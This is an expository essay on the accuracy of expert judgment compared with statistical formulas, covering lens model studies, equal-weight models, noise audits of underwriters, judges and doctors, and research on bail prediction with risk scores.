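| Worked example | .47 | .56 | .70 |
| Goldberg's clinicians | .28 | .31 | .46 |
| Average task in Kaufmann and colleagues | .39 | .46 | .73 |

On these figures, bad weights reduce accuracy much more than inconsistency does, but the .73 is almost certainly too high. In three of the studies, the judges used 19 cues to predict which of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent. Even if the cues were worthless, a formula with 19 weights fitted to 40 cases would have a correlation of around .70 with the outcomes, and it would then fail on new patients. Unless a study corrected for this, its R_e partly measures chance fitting, and its G compares the judge's weights with weights that are partly accidental. This makes conclusions about particular professions risky. The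 psychology experts in the meta-analysis, for example, had a G of only .17 and an R_s of .85, which looks like very consistent use of the wrong rule, but three of their four tasks had 17 or 19 cues for 40 cases or fewer. Goldberg's study had 861 patients for 11 cues, so chance fitting hardly affects it, and the clinicians' weights did reduce their accuracy more than their inconsistency did.

R_s is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because a judge who always applied the same nonlinear rule would have an R_s below 1. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of .78 between professionals' judgments of the same cases on two occasions. A judge who followed a linear rule with that much random variation would have an R_s of about .88, while the average R_s was .77. The two averages come from different studies, but the difference suggests that some of the apparent inconsistency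 is consistent use of the cues in ways that a linear formula misses. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticizes this tradition more broadly, arguing that its regression models capture how accurate people's judgments are but not how people reach them.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that models of people's own judgments did better than the people in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of .07 in the correlation (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 for students and .03 for experts, whose interval included zero. Experts had less inconsistency to remove, as their consistency (R_s) averaged .83 in the 2013 meta-analysis, compared with .71 for students. In four weather-forecasting tasks there was no gain.

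Kaufmann and colleagues also report a much larger gain, .23, after correcting the components for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. But this compares the models' corrected accuracy (.62) with the judges' uncorrected accuracy (.39). When both are corrected, the gain is .17. Even that is a doubtful estimate of what an employer would gain, and the uncorrected .07 is a better guide, because the correction partly removes unreliability that real judges have.

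### Equal weights

A model of the judge might do well because it distils the judge's expertise. To test this, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared such models with formulas whose weights did not come from an expert. They fixed the direction of each cue in advance, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour, but otherwise drew the weights at random, ten thousand times for each task. They also tried equal weights. Both methods need the cues on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would leave the grades with almost no influence. Dawes reports these average correlations with the outcome.

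| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
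| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

(The two rows on grades concern the same 90 students, so there are really four tasks. The .19 for the admissions committee in the fourth row rests on only 23 students.)

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and in two of the rows a good deal better, so the judges' particular weights added no detectable accuracy. The judges did know which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and a formula that consistently applied only this knowledge was more accurate than they were. Equal weights did better still, because an equal-weight formula is in effect the average of all the random ones, and averaging cancels out their separate errors.

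Such crude weights work because a formula's accuracy is its correlation with the best linear formula multiplied by R_e, and linear formulas with quite different weights correlate highly, as the statistician Samuel Wilks pointed out in 1938. (The product is G·R_e again, with the formula in the judge's place.) Suppose two unrelated cues are on the same scale, and the best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. A formula with equal weights correlates .95 with the best one. If the best formula has an accuracy of .50, the equal-weight formula has an accuracy of .47. Even a formula that reverses the best weights correlates .80 with the best one and has an accuracy of .40.

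The weights matter even less when the cues overlap, because each cue then carries some of the same information as the other. If the two cues correlate .5, the equal-weight formula correlates .98 with the best one, and the backwards formula correlates .93. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum. Near the best weights, halving the error in the weights cuts the loss of accuracy to about a quarter of what it was, so the last refinements add almost no accuracy.

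This is compatible with the earlier finding that bad weights reduce people's accuracy more than inconsistency does. Small departures from the best weights make little difference, but the judges' departures are larger. Dividing the models' accuracy in the table by that of the best formula gives the judges a G of between .46 and .72 on the tasks with real outcomes. Equal weights score between .74 and .89 by the same calculation. Judges can lose a lot of accuracy if they rely heavily on one cue and neglect several others, or if they take account of a useless one. Dawes describes the judges' weights as nearly optimal, which is hard to reconcile with his table.

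Equal weights also have an advantage when data are scarce, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better on new cases. In the grades task, with 90 students and ten cues, equal weights reached .60 and fitted weights .57. In the psychosis task, with nearly 80 patients per cue, fitted weights did clearly better, at .46 to .34. Yet Goldberg's five-scale rule for the same patients also uses equal weights, and it reached .44. With the right five scales and their signs already chosen, the best possible weights on all 11 scales would have added only .02.

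One of Dawes's formulas, which has no fitted weights, predicts how happy a couple is from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. In a Missouri study, one partner from each of 42 couples kept count of both. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, and all 12 unhappy couples did, so the difference sorted 40 of the 42 couples correctly. The result was weaker in an Oregon replication with 27 people, where the difference had a correlation of .40 with ratings of happiness, but neither cue alone was a significant predictor.

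People lose accuracy that they could easily recover. The Illinois judges' predictions accounted for 11 percent of the variation in grades, while adding up the same ten cues with equal weights accounted for 36 percent. Anyone can do that sum by hand, as long as they treat every file alike. A simple formula like this already provides most of the gain. With the same cues, a better way of choosing linear weights would add little, and a predictor that did much better would have to use the cues nonlinearly or find new ones.

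### What nonlinear rules and new cues could add

Many professionals believe they read cues in combination, so that the meaning of a high score on one scale depends on the others. Even where this is true, a simple sum of the cues may come close to the correct value. In their 1961 ellipse experiment, Yntema and Torgerson gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, shape and shade together in pairs and adding the three products. The rule has no linear terms, but an equal-weight sum of the three features correlated .97 with the values. A sum works this well when more of each feature always means a higher value, whatever the other features are. It would fail badly if, say, large ellipses were valuable only when dark and small ones only when light.

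Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, found nonlinear rules that helped in Goldberg's psychosis task, after decades of failed attempts. Goldberg had tried 65 such rules that clinicians commonly used, and only one was significantly related to what the linear formula left unexplained, no more than chance would produce. Ganzach instead looked for nonlinear patterns in the clinicians' ratings and tested them on the diagnoses. The most useful pattern involved how unequal a patient's scores were on the scales related to psychosis. At the time, a single strong symptom, such as mania, was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so one very high score was stronger evidence than two middling scores with the same average.

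Adding this rule and a similar one for the neurotic scales raised the correlation on new patients from .44 to .46 in one set of data and from .41 to .45 in another. The clinicians who relied more on the pattern in the psychotic scales also tended to have a higher C. Their belief that the profile contained more information than a sum of scores was therefore correct, but they lost far more accuracy by combining the scores inconsistently and with poor weights than these rules added.

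These data are old and include 11 cues, and a modern learning algorithm with many thousands of cases could test far more combinations than Ganzach did. Experiments are needed to show how much that adds, and the studies with the richest data are covered later. The equation implies only that any gain from nonlinear rules must come from what the linear formula leaves unexplained, which also includes the effects of missing cues and chance.

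Adding one rather weak cue can raise accuracy more than perfecting the weights does in the two-cue example above. Suppose a linear formula has an accuracy of .70, and we add a cue that correlates .30 with the outcome and is unrelated to the existing cues. Squared correlations add up for unrelated cues, so the new accuracy is the square root of .49 + .09, or .76. Starting from the .46 of the psychosis task, the same cue would raise accuracy to .55. Most new cues overlap with old ones, and a cue that repeats what the file already contains adds nothing, however well it predicts on its own.

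So far people have supplied most of the cues. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the skill in prediction is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and Dawes thought experts were good at choosing the variables but bad at adding them up. The pathologists who rated Hodgkin's biopsies are an example. Dawes compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts do but know which ones to consider.

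People also make errors in noticing cues, but most lens model studies don't measure these errors because they give the judge a sheet of numbers. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' judgments of written cases with their judgments of simulated patients. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients. Their consistency was no different, but G was lower because their use of vital signs and symptoms matched less closely how those cues relate to the outcome. If this holds in other professions, people at work fall further short of a good formula than studies of written cases suggest, at least when the formula is given accurate cues.

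## Noise audits: how much professionals disagree on the same case

Lens model studies examine one judge at a time. In practice, an insurance company gives a new case to whichever underwriter is free, and a court assigns one to whichever judge is next in the rotation. If colleagues would judge the same case differently, the result also depends on who gets it. Researchers measure this disagreement with a noise audit, in which many professionals independently judge the same few cases.

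In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe audits they ran at two financial firms. Managers at each firm wrote several realistic case files. About 70 employees of one firm and 50 of the other then spent half a day on two to four cases, putting a dollar amount on each as they would in their normal work. Everyone did this on the same day so nobody could hear about the cases beforehand, and the employees did not know the study was about consistency.

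An organization can run a noise audit without knowing the right answers. If two employees value the same case at $600 and $1,000, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the case is worth. This is useful for decisions such as loans, where a bank waits years to learn how an approved loan turned out and almost never learns what became of the applicants it rejected. Kahneman and colleagues divide the difference between the two amounts ($400) by their average ($800), which gives 50 percent. Their noise index is the average of this percentage over all pairs of employees.

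### Bias, noise and the gain from averaging

Bias is the average error of a set of judgments in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation among judgments that should be the same. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies these ideas to doctors who plan radiation treatment, gives the equation that connects them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose the right value for a case is 100, and half of the professionals say 95 and half say 115. Their errors are −5 and +15, so the mean squared error is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. The average judgment is 105, so the bias is 5. Every judgment lies 10 away from that average, so the noise is 10. The squared bias plus the squared noise is 25 + 100, which is also 125. This equality holds for any set of judgments, because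 each error is the bias plus a deviation from the average judgment. When we square that sum and take the mean, the cross term disappears because the deviations add up to zero.

Averaging several people's judgments reduces noise but not bias. If four people picked at random judge the case independently, the squared noise of their average is 25 instead of 100, so the expected squared error falls from 125 to 50. With sixteen people it falls to about 31. Adding more people cannot bring it below 25, the squared bias. These gains depend on people not conferring first. If the most senior of the four persuades the other three, their average is no better than that person's judgment.

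### Severity, patterns and occasions

Professionals can disagree because some are more severe in general, or because they react differently to particular cases. If two judges sentence the same robber and the same fraudster, one judge might give both offenders longer sentences than the other would, or one might be harsher on the robber and the other on the fraudster.

| | Robbery | Fraud | Average |
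|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Judge B | 5 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Average | 7 years | 3 years | 5 years |

Judge A is two years more severe than Judge B on average, a kind of difference researchers call level noise. If the judges differed only in this way, A would give 8 years for the robbery and 4 for the fraud, one more than the average each time. A actually gives a year more than that for the robbery and a year less for the fraud, while B does the reverse. These departures are pattern noise. Level noise and pattern noise are both 1 year here. Their squares add up to 2, which is the squared noise averaged over the two cases (4 for the robbery and 0 for the fraud).

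A judge may also sentence the same case differently on another day because of tiredness or time pressure. Measuring this occasion noise requires the same person to judge the same case more than once, and an audit that collects each judgment only once counts it as pattern noise. Pattern noise is broader than the inconsistency in the lens model because it also includes disagreement between judges who each apply their own weights consistently.

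### Underwriters, judges and doctors

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company that Kahneman was working with. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he recalls that the cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud and were routine for the specialists who priced them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* dates the study to 2015 and gives the number of underwriters as 48. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55 percent of their average, and the figure for two claims adjusters was 43 percent. The company's executives had predicted roughly 10 percent, which was also the median answer when Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries. A 55 percent difference makes the higher premium nearly 1.8 times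 the lower one, compared with about 1.1 times for a 10 percent difference.

At the two financial firms, the noise index averaged 48 and 60 percent, and it was at least 34 percent in every case. Executives there had expected 5 to 10 percent. Among employees with at least five years on the job, the index was 46 and 62 percent, so experience had not brought their judgments closer together. (One of these firms may be the insurance company, since the dates and numbers of people are similar.)

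The main audit of criminal sentencing is a 1979 survey of US federal judges, reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). Interviewers visited 264 judges and showed them 16 short descriptions of bank robberies and frauds. Each description included seven facts, such as the offender's age and record and the amount of money involved, and the judges chose any combination of prison, supervision and fine. The following table divides the variation in the sentences of 208 judges by source.

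| Source of variation | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judges' general severity | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Judges' different reactions to single features | 23% | 25% | 46% |
| Other combinations of features and judges | 11% | 19% | 12% |

The length of a prison sentence depended about as much on the judge as on the crime. The average sentence was seven years, and in *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein put the average difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years. The judges disagreed most about how serious different types of offence were, because some considered fraud much less serious than robbery and others did not. Clancy and colleagues warn that judges might disagree less if they had more than seven facts about a case, although they cite research in which sentencing and parole officials used no more than about five.

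*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* equates noise with what medicine has long called intra-rater reliability (one doctor's agreement with their own earlier ratings) and inter-rater reliability (agreement between doctors). Kahneman and colleagues cite pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, with a correlation of only .61 between their two ratings. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated and equally large, a single rating cannot correlate more than about .78 (the square root of .61) with the true severity. Averaging two ratings by the same pathologist would raise that limit to about .87.

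Psychiatrists often disagree about a patient's diagnosis. Prospect's *Signal failure* mentions a study in which two psychiatrists independently reviewed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the diagnosis only half the time. Later editions of the profession's diagnostic manual introduced explicit criteria to reduce such disagreement. But *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that in field trials of the fifth edition, agreement was between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

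### Audits since 2024

In sentencing audits, a busy judge may not think hard about a made-up case that fits on a card. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoids this problem by using a Polish exam for aspiring judges, who have 390 minutes to write a sentencing judgment from a court file of over 100 pages. All 232 candidates had the same file, and their results affect their career prospects. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent imposed a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine, and the prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. So neither thin descriptions nor a lack of effort can explain all of the disagreement in the older study. But the candidates were beginners, and each sentenced only one case, so the results cannot show whether a harsh candidate is harsh in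 general.

Audits of predictions have found even larger differences. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks to a rare kingfisher, the sihek, after its release into the wild. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94 to 151 percent, depending on the disease. A difference of 151 percent means that one guess is about seven times the other.

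*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) graded professional analysts' financial models against other professionals' models of the same company. The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33 out of 1. Analysts agreed most on numbers close to something observable and less on those that needed more judgment, such as forecast revenue. Even the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, was close enough in only 66 percent of comparisons, so some of the disagreement probably comes from analysts using different conventions or dates.

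Disagreement can also affect the answer key. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024) found both level and pattern noise among the people who label test questions. This noise changed the measured performance of people and of ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant amount. When human labels determine which answers count as correct, some of the error measured in a person or model may come from the labels.

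### Comparisons of real caseloads

Many well-known figures on noise come from comparing officials who receive similar mixtures of cases, ideally by lot, rather than from audits, in which several people judge the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, give the example of patent applications, whose success depends significantly on which examiner receives them. For asylum, Peter (2021), in *Noise*, repeats the book's figure that an applicant's chances may be as low as 5 percent or as high as 88 percent depending on the judge. These comparisons have the advantage of using real decisions instead of hypothetical cases. But 5 and 88 percent are extremes, so they exaggerate the difference between two typical judges, and some of the difference may come from the cases if the assignment was not quite random.

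Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that the average sentences of two typical US federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, after federal sentencing guidelines came in. The 1979 survey found a much larger difference, about 50 percent. This is partly because averages over a caseload hide pattern noise. Judges A and B in the example differ by two years on average, but by four years on the robber's sentence. Pattern noise of the size found in the survey would explain only part of the discrepancy, though, so the survey's short hypothetical cases may have exaggerated the disagreement.

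BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes more direct evidence of pattern noise in real courts. Judges who favour tough sentences are stricter on average, but judges frequently violate the assumption that a stricter judge is stricter in every case, which economists often make when they study the effects of prison.

TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared the judges with the highest and lowest median sentences in each of 159 courthouses. Their medians differed by 16 months or more in half of the courthouses, by more than 60 months in five, and not at all in seven. Because these are extremes, the gap will tend to be larger in courthouses with more judges.

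In the largest recent study of this kind, *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. The experts rated each paper good, very good or exceptional. Differences in how severe the experts were overall accounted for 26 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers accounted for 18 percent. When the analysis also allowed for experts giving different weight to features such as novelty, the experts accounted for 61 percent of the variation, and the papers and journals for 7 percent.

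The 61 percent may partly reflect how people use the labels, because the experts themselves ticked the features that described each paper. At least three quarters of the papers had only one rating, although restricting the analysis to papers and experts with two or more ratings gave similar results. The experts also chose which papers to recommend, so the sample included few bad ones. When cases differ little in quality, even modest disagreement accounts for a large share of the variation. The same experts might look much more reliable if they had to rate everything that gets published.

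### From noise to headroom

If a task has a true answer, a noise audit gives a minimum for how far professionals fall short of attainable accuracy. Their mean squared error as individuals exceeds the squared error of their averaged answer by exactly the variance of their answers (noise²), whatever the true answer is. The averaged answer uses only the file and what those people already know, so accuracy at least that good is attainable with the same information. If the valuations at the first financial firm follow a bell curve, a noise index of 48 percent implies a standard deviation of a little over 40 percent of the average valuation, and the typical error of its employees (the square root of their mean squared error) must be at least that large.

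The rest of the headroom depends on the error in the averaged answer, which an audit does not measure. If every professional said 150 when the truth was 100, there would be no noise and a squared error of 2,500. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* attributes to Kahneman and his co-authors the point that noise implies error but a lack of noise does not imply accuracy. With real outcomes, the error in the average also includes chance and missing information, and separating these from mistakes that everyone shares requires other evidence.

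Goldberg's 29 clinicians, who distinguished psychosis from neurosis, show roughly how much shared error can remain after averaging. Averaging their judgments should have cancelled most of the noise, but it closed less than half of the gap in accuracy between the typical clinician and the best linear formula. Removing noise therefore helped these clinicians less than better weights would have, although Kahneman and colleagues call freedom from noise the key advantage of algorithms.

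Removing much of the noise from probability forecasts may improve their score only slightly. If forecasters' probabilities for an event have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging them improves the Brier score (0 to 1) by 0.1², or 0.01. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the improvement is 0.04.

An audit also doesn't show how accurate the best professionals are. In the earlier example, those who said 95 were as accurate as the average of the whole group. If half had said 100 and half 120, the noise would still have been 10, but half of the professionals would have been exactly right. Someone who sees only the judgments can't tell these situations apart or identify the accurate half.

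### Criticisms of *Noise* and the replies

Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein brought much of this evidence together in their book *Noise* (2021). Prospect objects that the error equation, which the book uses to justify reducing noise, requires a true value, which a prison sentence does not have. The three concede in the book that "the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments", but they still recommend averaging people's best guesses in such cases. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman argues that judges should be interchangeable and give the same sentence in the same case.

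That is a good argument about fairness, and Prospect accepts that varied sentences are unfair, but it does not make the average sentence more correct than the others. The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers the word "variation" to "noise". In *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), he points out that voters given the same facts choose different candidates, and nobody considers that a malfunction. The survey of federal judges partly supports him. When the judges named the main purpose of a sentence, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, a majority agreed on one purpose in only three of the 16 cases. Those who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer prison terms than those who wanted to rehabilitate. (They named the purpose after choosing the sentence, so it may partly be a justification.) In a subsample of 116 judges, attitudes to punishment, political views,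 region and similar factors accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in average prison terms. Sentencing studies are therefore good evidence of unequal treatment but poor evidence of how much more accurate judgments could be. Insurance prices, biopsy readings and disease forecasts do have better and worse answers. Medical treatment decisions lie in between, since nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on the alternative.

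Prospect's other main objection is that errors in one direction may do more harm than errors in the other. Underestimating how much a lift can carry wastes money, while overestimating it can kill people, so a company might do better to keep a spread of estimates than to converge on a wrong one. Unequal harm alone does not refute the case for averaging, because the average estimate never does more harm than the individual estimates do on average, as long as each further unit of error does at least as much harm as the one before. The objection holds when the harm jumps suddenly at a threshold. If the lift falls whenever the estimate is above 100, half of the estimates in the earlier example (95 and 115) are safe, but the average of 105 is not.

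Gelman's sharpest criticism is that the book wrongly claims that causation implies correlation. A driver who presses the accelerator harder on a hill to hold a steady speed is affecting the speed, but the pressure on the accelerator and the speed need not be correlated. Kahneman replied in the comments with an example in which the known factors predict little of the outcome. Gelman agreed that such limits on prediction are worth knowing but thought the claim about causation added nothing. He also admitted that he was judging the book by its title, one error and an interview. The audits measure disagreement directly, so they don't depend on the mistaken claim.

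The book's advice on reducing noise is more open to criticism. In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, Gelman endorses Sood's view that the subject deserves a book but that the recommendations come from a selective and uncritical reading of often weak research. Kelly, in *Sound Judgment*, is more favourable. To the objections that reducing noise is costly, difficult and dehumanizing, the authors reply that fairness requires less noise, and Kelly agrees. Whether a given remedy works is a separate question. The seven experts on the sihek estimated 20 quantities in two rounds, using a procedure that includes discussion. From the first round to the second, noise rose for nine quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

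## Bail, medicine and hiring: what prediction errors cost

Noise audits often use invented cases, but economists have studied prediction errors in real decisions: which defendants judges jail before trial, which emergency patients doctors test for a heart attack, and which applicants managers hire. Courts, hospitals and employers record what happened afterwards for only some of these people. For example, a court finds out whether a released defendant came back for trial, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

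### The missing outcomes

The selective labels problem arises when the decisions researchers want to evaluate also determine whose outcomes (the "labels") get recorded. Ignoring it can make a formula look better than it is. Suppose a formula uses only criminal records, while a judge also reads that some defendants have threatened a witness. The judge jails those defendants and releases the rest, and 10 percent of the released defendants with clean records get into trouble. A formula that released everybody with a clean record would also release the more dangerous defendants the judge jailed, so the risk would be higher than the 10 percent a researcher might estimate from the judge's releases.

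Best-case and worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes reveal little about how judges compare with a statistical model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges with the risk score their court gave them. If the jailed defendants could all have behaved well if released, or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

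Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, which is nearly random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so a researcher can use the lenient judges' cases to test a formula. The steps below show how, using made-up numbers.

1. Two judges each receive 100 defendants by lot. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 get into trouble. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do.
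2. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and jails on paper the ten to whom the formula gives the highest risk.
3. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If six of the ten were among those who got into trouble, 12 troublemakers remain, compared with the strict judge's 15.

The formula has prevented a fifth of the misconduct without jailing more people, and the researcher didn't have to guess any outcomes. Comparing the two at the same release rate also separates strictness from accuracy, since a judge who jails more people because they worry more about crime has not made a prediction error. But the method can't show whether the ten people the lenient judge jailed should have gone free.

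Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share of defendants the judge released, then extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Some judges released over 95 percent of defendants, so the line did not have to extend far. The researchers repeated the exercise for defendants at or below each level of the risk score, to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released exactly those people. Together, these estimates show how the score would perform at any judge's release rate.

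### Bail in New York

The best-known estimate of the harm from judges' errors comes from New York City, where judges decide whom to detain by predicting who would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of thousands of the city's cases and used the near-random assignment of judges to deal with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. In one simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail either reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

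In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. Judges may care most about violence or about treating racial groups equally, and a model that predicted only the average offence might do badly on both, but such priorities can't easily explain all of these results.

By the same figures, about three quarters of the crime the model was meant to prevent still happened, even though the model had far more cases to learn from than any judge will see in a career.

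### Judges who overrule a risk score

The 62 judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied in a large mid-Atlantic city saw a risk score for each defendant, whereas the judges in the New York comparison never saw the model they were compared with. The score was a simple points system based on facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. These judges also received a short report with facts left out of the score, such as whether a defendant was homeless or might be a danger to a witness. They generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overruled the score in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

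Misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the court had followed the score at the same release rates. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random.

These results say more about the judges than about the quality of the score, which is poor.

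| How the court chooses whom to release | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions (83% released) | 15.9% |
| At random, or releasing everyone | 14.7% |
| Following the risk score (just over 80% released) | 13.8% |
| Perfect foresight (83% released) | 0% |

Using the score to choose whom to jail reduces misconduct by only about 6 percent compared with choosing at random. Someone with perfect foresight could eliminate misconduct, because the judges already jail 17 percent of defendants and fewer than that would commit misconduct if released. That accuracy is unattainable, but the comparison shows how little of the misconduct the score prevents.

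A machine-learning model of the kind used in New York, given the same facts as the points system, lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points on average and outperformed 95 percent of the judges. So a points system that a clerk could add up achieved most of the model's improvement over the judges, which fits the earlier finding that a simple formula usually comes close to the best one. Much more improvement would probably require facts that neither the points system nor the model uses.

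The finding that most judges do worse than chance (69 percent of them, with a standard error of 14 points) is less certain than the finding that most do worse than the score (90 percent, with a standard error of 6 points). Taken at face value, the figures in the table imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble if released, fewer than among those the judges did release. If the true rate for all defendants is at the top of its margin of error, the figure for the jailed rises to about 20 percent, and the judges do better than chance.

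Something similar may happen in medicine. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that has published treatment guidelines. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

### What the best judges know

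Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half to tell skill from luck. Judges whose misconduct rate was predicted from the earlier half to be 1 point above the score's averaged 0.69 points above it in the later half. The standard error is large (0.27), but a good part of the difference between judges seems to be skill.

Years on the bench, a law degree and political affiliation had no detectable relation to judges' performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only one of eight characteristics with a detectable effect, and only barely, so it could be due to chance.

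To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers modeled each group's release decisions using the facts that went into the score. The models of the better and worse judges performed almost identically, so the two groups used those facts in much the same way. In the terms of the lens model, the better judges outperformed their model because they knew something beyond the formula, while the worse judges did worse than theirs because what they added was mostly noise.

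Defendants released by the worse judges had a misconduct rate 3.5 points above the score's, while the rate for the model of those judges' decisions was only 0.7 points above it. About four fifths of the extra misconduct therefore came from the judges' departures from their own usual practice. In the lens model studies, bad weights were the bigger source of error. The results may differ because these judges saw the score, which would have pulled their weights towards sensible values. The difference may also be partly an artefact of sorting the judges by their results, since a judge with bad luck would have landed in the worse group.

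Some of the better judges' advantage came from information in the report. The worse judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts risk well, and easier on those with a warning from the pretrial officer, which does predict risk. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems when setting bail, while the worse judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

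The worse judges may also have reacted more to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, a judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 5 percentage points over the next four shifts, then recovered. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges and did not fall among the better ones, but with standard errors of 2.2 points on each estimate, the difference between the groups is not quite conclusive. A one-day audit cannot detect this kind of occasion noise.

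I would be cautious about reading the better judges' record as pure foresight, though.

The better judges were more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment (by 9 percentage points) and supervision (by 13 points), while the worse judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision keep people out of trouble, some of the better judges had low misconduct rates because they changed what defendants did rather than because they predicted it better. The "better" group also includes any judge with more than a 10 percent chance of beating the score, so many of its members may do worse than the score.

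### Lay people and a two-variable rule

COMPAS is a commercial tool widely used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid compared its accuracy with that of 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. A rule using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

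This result is at least as much a criticism of the tool as a defence of human judgment. Untrained volunteers, a commercial product and a two-variable rule all reached about the same accuracy, most likely because the descriptions contain only a little useful information and all three used most of it.

The volunteers also learned after each answer whether they had been right, an advantage that judges lack. In their 2020 follow-up, Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially large when the volunteers got no feedback, and algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions included more risk factors. These conditions are closer to a real court, because a bail judge gets a fuller file and slow, patchy feedback.

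### Mistakes or different aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but had another reason for the release, such as the defendant's children. The law in the mid-Atlantic city forbids this, since judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, but judges don't always follow the law. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with other definitions of misconduct. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of the judges did worse than the score, almost the same as before. The share was at least 74 percent in every group they examined when they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. The judges who predicted better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally, so the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

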